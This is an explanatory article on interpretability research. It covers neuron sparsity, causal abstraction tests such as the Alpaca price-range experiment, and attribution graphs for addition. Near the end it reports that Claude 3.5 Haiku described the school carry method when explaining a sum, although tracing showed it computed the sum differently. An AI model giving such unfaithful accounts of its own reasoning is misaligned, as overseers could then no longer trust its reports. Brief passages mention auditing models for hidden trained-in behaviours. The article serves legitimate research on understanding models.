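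The number 200 is small partly because the question is narrow. The averages preserve everything the test sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. The explanation leaves out neurons that are equally active for singular and plural subjects, just as people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire. The attention layers, which move information between words, also kept working. So the 200 neurons explain why the model chose "have" over "has", given that the rest of the model was working normally.

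The researchers also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the step from the city to the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

### Removing the weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the model's behaviour as a whole. Cammarata co-wrote the study, which is the technical companion to his essay. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are grouped into experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

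At a loss of 2, for example, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, and a 2.9% increase in loss would lower that to 12.8%. This is a modest change on average, though an average can hide large errors on a few tokens. The result shows that most activations are individually and jointly unimportant at a given moment, but not that the remaining ones are readable, which the researchers tested separately.

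Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's strong activations and how later neurons used them, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations, even if these have more than one function.

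An AI agent then wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and a second model used the description in three tests:

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. After ablating the neuron, the researchers used these estimates in its place and recovered 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired. This worked where activations were high.
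- It wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because a random passage seldom has anything to do with Colorado. If a neuron fired in one passage in 1,000, and the model missed 5% of those passages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would make about 50 false detections for every correct one. The second is stricter, because the estimates had to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. The third rules out descriptions that only summarize a few examples, although, like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, it concerns extreme activations.

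All these results depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to reveal problems nobody has anticipated, so a description needs to hold for unfamiliar inputs. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

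### What a neuron adds

Most studies describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at the neuron's output instead. A neuron affects a transformer by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Even when very different inputs activate the neuron, it can only add or subtract some amount of that vector.

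One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks as polysemantic as the one for cats and cars if judged only by these inputs. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap translated the vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to express. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The low rate is less surprising than it may seem,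 because each neuron has only one vector to add, and this method can't easily count contributions that don't correspond to words.

"John" explains well what the neuron does to the output, but not why the neuron was active. Explaining how the model knew who wrote the Gospel would also require the neurons and attention layers that detected the question. Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts. Facts in the model are therefore distributed, as Hinton and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s, but over neurons that people can often name.

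In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. None of these uses requires understanding the whole network.

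### Larger models use more neurons at once

The figure of 92.2% came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a 2026 post by the group inneratom-ai, reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was higher, about 286,000 compared with about 14,000.

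| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from how the test sets its limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount and the test is stricter for them. This probably doesn't account for a 20-fold difference, but it does affect the exact ratios.

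The group also questions how sparse the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any activations from its shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. If these neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, it had to keep 12% to stay within the same loss.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so a neuron in an expert for computer code might seem to respond to one symbol because it never receives ordinary prose. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity seems to come from the sorting. The group had not yet tried this on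 the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The study measured how many neurons a model needs, so it doesn't show that the neurons are unreadable. Even 286,000 neurons could each have a clear label.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Cammarata's and the older view. In a well-trained model that is using most of its capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has a greater need for compression, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, in which there were fewer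 active components than neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the difference. Its neurons, about 460,000 in total, all add their vectors to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is about 112 neurons per dimension, so the vectors can't all be at right angles, even if every neuron has exactly one function. The position also fits the theoretical result that computing with features generally takes more dimensions than storing them. But the position is a prediction about typical models, and the toy networks of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did compute with overlapping features when large errors carried a heavy enough penalty.

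If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly and would need dictionaries or similar tools only for the residual stream, where Anthropic's researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge entry.

A more basic difficulty is that contributions may be readable separately but not in combination. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector in a pair worked well for its own task, but their sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt also trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. These vectors came from a deliberate search for such effects, so the vectors that neurons add may combine and scale more predictably. Still, the results show that knowing what two contributions do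 separately is not enough to predict what they do together.

### From labels to an explanation

Several well-known researchers doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. MIT Technology Review, as paraphrased by *Media Monitor*, reported three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata himself has said that some people took the claims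 too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the later studies, which included interventions and predictions that could have failed. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings people understand, while Cammarata gives the share of neuron poles with a recognizable job. In Llama 3.1 8B, two neighbouring layers have about 206 million pairs of neurons between them, and labelling each neuron does not explain how the neurons in those pairs interact.

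An explanation made of readable neurons can still be very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and reading them at five seconds each would take almost 400 hours. A complete account at this level could be accurate but useless to a person, like a full list of everything that had to happen for two cars to collide.

Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but it has moved away from that aim for practical reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. It wants to detect misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and to find out why a model did something unwanted.

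Asking why a model wrote "have" and not "has" is a narrower question, and it reduced the relevant neurons to about 200. That is still far too many for a person to keep track of, but many of them may carry the same information. If so, researchers could describe those neurons with a single variable, whether the subject is plural, and test that description by changing them all at once.

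## Does a language model use a given variable? The price-tag experiment

Describing those 200 neurons with a single variable is a causal claim. Changing them all together should make the network behave as if only that variable had changed. Causal abstraction is the theory that makes such claims exact. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used it to test how a language model checks whether a price lies between two limits.

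### Two models and a map

The theory compares two causal models. One is the network, whose variables are its activations. The other is a small model that a researcher writes, with a few named variables and rules connecting them. A map translates activations into values of the named variables. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network, under that map, if changing an activation and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then changing the matching variable.

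Researchers cannot try every possible change, so they test the claim with interchange interventions, which patch both models at once. They choose a base input and a source input. In the network, they replace part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation. In the small model, they give one variable the value it has for the source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two models then give the same output. As Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT*, a high score supports the hypothesis for the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

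To run the test, a researcher must decide which part of the activation to replace. Early studies replaced groups of neurons, but this fails when each neuron mixes several variables.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Suppose two neurons store the variables a and b as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the same mixture as "Italian" and "old" in the earlier example. The base input has a = 1 and b = 0, so both neurons are at 0.71. The source input has a = 0 and b = 0, so both are at 0. Replacing the base's value of a with the source's should produce a = 0 and b = 0.

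If we copy only the first neuron's activation from the source, the two activations become 0 and 0.71. Their sum divided by √2 gives a = 0.5, and their difference divided by √2 gives b = −0.5. The swap makes half the intended change to a and also changes b, which was not intended. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, no input produces this state.

The direction for a is (1, 1)/√2. Along it, the base has the value 1 and the source has the value 0. Replacing 1 with 0 moves both neurons to 0, which is the right state. A different source, with a = 0 and b = 1, has its neurons at 0.71 and −0.71. Copying the first neuron now changes nothing, because it is at 0.71 for both inputs, so a researcher might conclude that the network stores a somewhere else. Swapping along the direction for a still gives a = 0, from the source, and leaves b at 0, its value in the base.

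In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that learns it, called distributed alignment search. The method multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh(base) + m ∘ Rh(source)]

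The mask m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The rest of the network then runs from h′. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the answer that the small model predicts more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers measure accuracy on pairs they did not use to train R.

Geiger and colleagues first tried this on a small network that receives two pairs of items and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The search found one subspace for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches", with 100% accuracy.

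They also got 100% on a second task, in which a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace for this variable turned out to split into separate representations of the two words. Swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation, so the perfect score did not show that the model stored the relation.

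### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts and no otherwise, then gave the item's price. All the amounts were between $0.00 and $9.99. The task is simple because models of that size at the time failed most problems that required an intermediate step. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right.

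The researchers wrote four small causal models, each of which always gives the correct answer:

- The lower-bound model has one yes/no variable, whether the price is above the lower limit. Its final step also checks the upper limit.
- The two-bound model has a yes/no variable for each limit.
- The midpoint model finds the middle of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
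- The bracket model stores the range as a single variable and compares the price with it.

These models give the same ordinary answers but differ under interventions. Suppose the base question is whether $1.50 is between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source question is whether $9.50 is between $3.50 and $8.50. Both answers are no, because the base price is too low and the source price is too high. If Alpaca has a variable for "above the lower limit", copying it from the source should change the base answer to yes, because $1.50 is already below the upper limit. Copying the source's price instead would leave the answer at no, because $9.50 is above the base's upper limit of $7.50. This pair can therefore distinguish the yes/no variable from the price.

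Under the midpoint model, the answer for a price of $4.00 and a range from $3.50 to $8.50 is yes, because the price is $2.00 from the midpoint of $6.00 and half the width is $2.50. Replacing the midpoint with $7.00 would put the price $3.00 away and should change the answer to no.

Wu and colleagues extended the search so that it also learned how many coordinates to swap. They trained separate rotations for seven layers and for each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. These are the best accuracies they found, with the approximate scores for random rotations:

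| Small model | Random rotation | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Two bounds | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first two models clearly fit better, and they are compatible because the lower-bound model leaves one of the two variables unnamed. Their scores can slightly exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 85% because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would have got wrong.

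The evidence against the midpoint and bracket models is weaker than it looks in the table. Each model depends on a variable that Alpaca could compute before it reached the price, because the two limits come first in the prompt. Alpaca could store that variable at those earlier tokens and use it later, but the search covered only one token before the price, as a control. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a failed search does not prove a variable is absent, since a rotation could miss one that the network stores in a highly non-linear way.

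Accuracy was high for swaps made around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and for swaps made at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca compares the price with the limits soon after reading it, then copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer. Each variable took up 5–10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. A yes/no value needs only one dimension in principle, so these subspaces may hold other information.

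The search was slow because each rotation took about an hour and a half to train. Chang and colleagues later shortened such searches by first comparing the effects of simpler swaps, then training rotations only in the most promising places. On a multiple-choice task, this was about 20 times faster than the full search, with similar accuracy.

### New limits, new words and an untrained network

A rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, and Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, so it could have learned patterns specific to those examples. They therefore tested learned rotations on changed prompts without retraining the rotations.

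In one test, the researchers learned a rotation for the lower-bound model using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, then applied it to the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The accuracy was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. The two-bound model still scored 0.83 when they put irrelevant sentences before the instruction, such as one about koalas taking naps, and when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The rotation worked less well at the last token in the top layers, probably because Alpaca has begun to compute its output word by then.

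On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-bound model scored 0.71, compared with 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answered correctly. The high scores appeared at mostly the same layers and tokens, so the researchers think Alpaca may use the same method in both cases and narrowly miss the right answer. With only two possible answers, though, some of the agreement could be chance, so 0.71 is weaker evidence than it looks.

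As a further control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of a model with the same architecture but random weights, which cannot do the task. The best rotation scored 69%, little better than the 66% from always giving the more common answer. They also found a subspace that pushed the random network towards the words "dog" and "give". With enough dimensions, a search can find directions that control the output of a network that computes nothing useful. But the accuracy fell to zero on every changed prompt, and also when they applied the rotation to a second random network. The transfer results are therefore better evidence that Alpaca makes these comparisons than the original scores are.

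### Pathways that a swap can open

Transfer tests cannot catch every mistake. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that a swap can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. This can happen when the learned direction mixes two parts of the activation. One part varies with the variable but does not affect the output. The other part is dormant, meaning that it stays the same for all normal inputs, but it would affect the output if it changed.

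A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose a variable v is either 1 or −1, and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neurons 1 and 3 both hold v, while neuron 2 is always zero:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, v = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, v = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows a swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The base's value along this direction is 0.71 and the source's is −0.71, so the swap subtracts 1 from both neurons. The output becomes −1, as it should if this direction held v. But the network normally computes its output from neuron 3, which the swap does not change. Swapping neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone would not have changed the output. The false result would also transfer to new inputs, because neuron 1 always holds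 v.

Wu, Geiger and others disputed some of this criticism in 2024. One way to detect the problem is to compare the activations after a swap with normal ones. In the example, neuron 2 is at −1 after the swap, but in normal operation it is always zero.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that the swapped activations in the price-tag experiment lay further from Alpaca's natural activations than a comparison set of natural activations did. They found the same for sparse autoencoder reconstructions and for interventions that add the average difference between two groups of inputs.

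Swaps tend to produce unnatural activations because combining coordinates from two points in a shape can give a point outside it. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that among convex shapes, only a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates contains every point that swaps can produce.

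An unnatural activation can be harmless. Alpaca might store how far the price is above the lower limit, while later layers use only whether this margin is positive. A swap could then combine a price of $3 with a margin of $5, which is impossible when the limits can't be negative. Alpaca would still answer correctly, and we would have identified the right variable. The swap would be misleading only about how Alpaca uses the exact size of the margin.

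In other cases, the damage appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention changed the answer to A, as intended, by activating a neuron that is silent for all natural inputs. But when another input was between 0.75 and 1, the same intervention produced a third answer, C, which normally requires that input to exceed 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would have missed this side effect.

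To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of the rotation that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In the price-tag experiment, a small weight on this term made the swapped activations more natural without lowering accuracy. In artificial data, the term also helped rotations transfer to classes outside the training set. More natural activations are less likely to activate a dormant pathway, but Grant and colleagues warn that they still can.

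### When the map does the computing

Distributed alignment search requires the map to be a rotation, although the definition of causal abstraction does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves.

The proof depends on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Different inputs must give different activations in every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that all five are reasonable for real networks, though some can fail.

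This result is possible because an unrestricted map can do the computing itself, so the network only has to pass on the answer. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input from the activation, calculate any variable from that input, and choose a new activation that leads to the required answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small circuit that takes two pairs of items and checks whether both pairs match or neither does. One part computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part stores whether the second pair matches, but this can be inferred because the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. An unrestricted map can therefore present "the second pair matches" as one of the circuit's variables.

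Suppose both pairs match, so both stored values are yes. A researcher then changes the first value to no and keeps the second at yes. The two values now differ, so the map must also change the stored answer to no. The output agrees with the small model, but only because the map changed the answer itself. A rotation could not do this, because whether two values are equal is not a weighted sum of them.

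Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The small causal model had one variable, the order in which the names appear.

The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm. Even when the weights were random, the alignment was essentially 100% accurate for models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores from the start. By contrast, a linear map's scores rose roughly as the model learned the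 task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

These maps had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. In a separate experiment on matching pairs, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one item. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones.

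### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This makes sense because the next layer can use a variable stored along a direction without first decoding it. If a map needs eight layers of its own to extract a variable, the network would probably need a lot of computation to use that variable too.

But some networks store information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store an item's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Some features in language models need several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle, but a rotation can handle these by swapping several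 coordinates at once. Banning all non-linear maps could therefore hide real variables in some networks, though it may hide few in language models.

Requiring the map to be linear is not a sufficient restriction either, as the "dog" and "give" subspace shows. Sutter and colleagues also do not consider this restriction justified in every case. They could not give a formal reason to treat the linear map's close match with the model's learning as support for linear representations, though they found it tempting. They also note that the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task. Researchers working on linear probes faced the same problem and never settled how complex a probe should be.

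Geiger, Harding and Icard instead count a map as explanatory if it continues to work on inputs nobody has tried. They accept that even a contrived map gives real control over the network for the inputs it covers, and that the network therefore implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But people usually want an explanation that also predicts what will happen with new inputs, and a linear restriction is useful to the extent that it helps find maps that work on them.

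In the price-tag experiment, this means that the map should keep working when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the comparison. The rotations kept working with new limits, irrelevant sentences and different answer words. A harder test would state the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate such variables, which helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, including some where other prediction methods could fail. Working across such changes is close to Woodward's idea of stability.

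### Inputs on which a hypothesis fails

An accuracy of 0.86 could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong for every input, or that it is right for most inputs and badly wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

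They tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R". At one location, the hypothesis that the activation held the final answer scored about 0.78. The hypothesis worked mostly on inputs where "P and Q" was false. The final answer there is R, so the activation probably held R. Repeating the procedure revealed "P and Q" as a separate variable, and then P as one of its parts. The formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)" always gives the same answers, but the intermediate variables showed that the model was not using it.

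In a second test, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them. The hypothesis was that it finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but mostly failed for the six in between. An earlier study had noticed this pattern by examining each position separately, while the new method found it without researchers having to single out position. The explanation therefore has to be limited to statements near the start or end of the list.

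A third test shows how a high score within a group can mislead. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Its overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it reached about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping two cities that share a language should not change the answer, so a subspace with no effect would also score well. High accuracy within a group supports a hypothesis only if the group includes swaps that should change the answer.

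The method also requires someone to propose a hypothesis first, and Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable. If several variables interact and each is located imperfectly, there may be no large group of inputs for which the whole hypothesis works.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Several algorithms can fit the same network, and different networks can implement the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore ask whether two networks work in the same way, which is an easier question because answering it doesn't require describing how they work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

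To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If a variant of the first network is no more similar to the first network than to the second, the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure. The score is near 1 when the networks are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly different.

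Sun and Toneva checked the method by making 100 networks for each of six hand-designed algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected how closely related the algorithms were as well as whether they were the same.

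On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, the average scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier manual studies, which found that each family uses its own mechanism at every size examined. Researchers may therefore be able to study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters in place of one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task. But the method relies on linear similarity, so it may miss a match between networks that store the same variables in different non-linear forms. It also doesn't identify the algorithm, so explaining why the larger model chose "Juana" still requires an explanation of the smaller one.

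## How language models add, and how they say they add

In the price-tag experiment, researchers had to guess which variables the model might use. They have a better starting point with addition, because most people learn the same method at school. To add 36 and 59, we add the last digits to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9. The causal factors are the four digits and the carry. But every valid method gives 95, so a correct answer doesn't show that a language model uses these factors.

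### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace the steps behind a single output. They trained a sparse dictionary to imitate the model's neurons. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add to the stream. They could then study the features instead of the neurons.

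An attribution graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each direct effect of one feature on another. An arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects the two. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines its activation. To make the effects add up, the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed from the original run and add "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

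The graph describes the imitation, and the original model might work differently. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model.

### Two routes to 95

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. To see what a feature did when the model added numbers, Ameisen and colleagues recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

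In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. A parallel path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. These two paths then combine with a third path of intermediate precision. If the estimate narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only candidate ending in 5. This method needs no separate variable for the carry, because the estimate covers the whole sum.

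The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such a step is necessary because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. A feature's total input for a pair of digits is a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, so the feature would also respond to a pair that sums to 4 or 6.

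To test the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Doing this to the features for a number ending in 6 collapsed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the estimate. But doing the same to the features for 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of the last digit.

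The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 was likely to last about 39 minutes. Its effect across these different contexts is stable in Woodward's sense.

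### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with dictionary features, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, although the test left out the easiest tokens.

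Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from "36" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it. The simplified diagrams also leave out features that represent that the prompt is about arithmetic or that a number should come next. The model needs these features, but they are background conditions, like oxygen in a fire.

The graph is good evidence for the two paths, since interventions on them changed the answer. It shows no carry, but because of these gaps, the model could still compute one in the part the graph doesn't explain.

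### The method Claude described

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when the model was given the sum alone.

They attribute the mismatch to how the model learns each skill. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes make its answers more accurate. Training doesn't require the explanation to match the computation.

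The arithmetic in Claude's explanation is correct, but the explanation also makes the causal claim that a carried 1 produced the 9 in 95. If that were true, removing the carried 1 should have changed the answer to 85, and the graph contains no such variable. This is a single example from one model, so we can't infer from it how often such explanations are wrong. It does mean that a clear explanation with correct arithmetic is weak evidence about how a model got its answer.

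### Adding angles

The labels in the graph describe what each feature responds to, but not how the model arranges numbers in its activations. Other researchers studied this arrangement and found that it contains circles.

Suppose the digits from 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a clock face. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding the angles gives the last digit of the sum but loses the carry, because a full turn returns to the same position.

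A network can store a position on a circle as two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle. It can then add angles x and y with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 6 and 9, the cosines are −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are −0.59. The first identity gives a cosine of −1 and the second gives a sine of 0, which is the point at 180 degrees.

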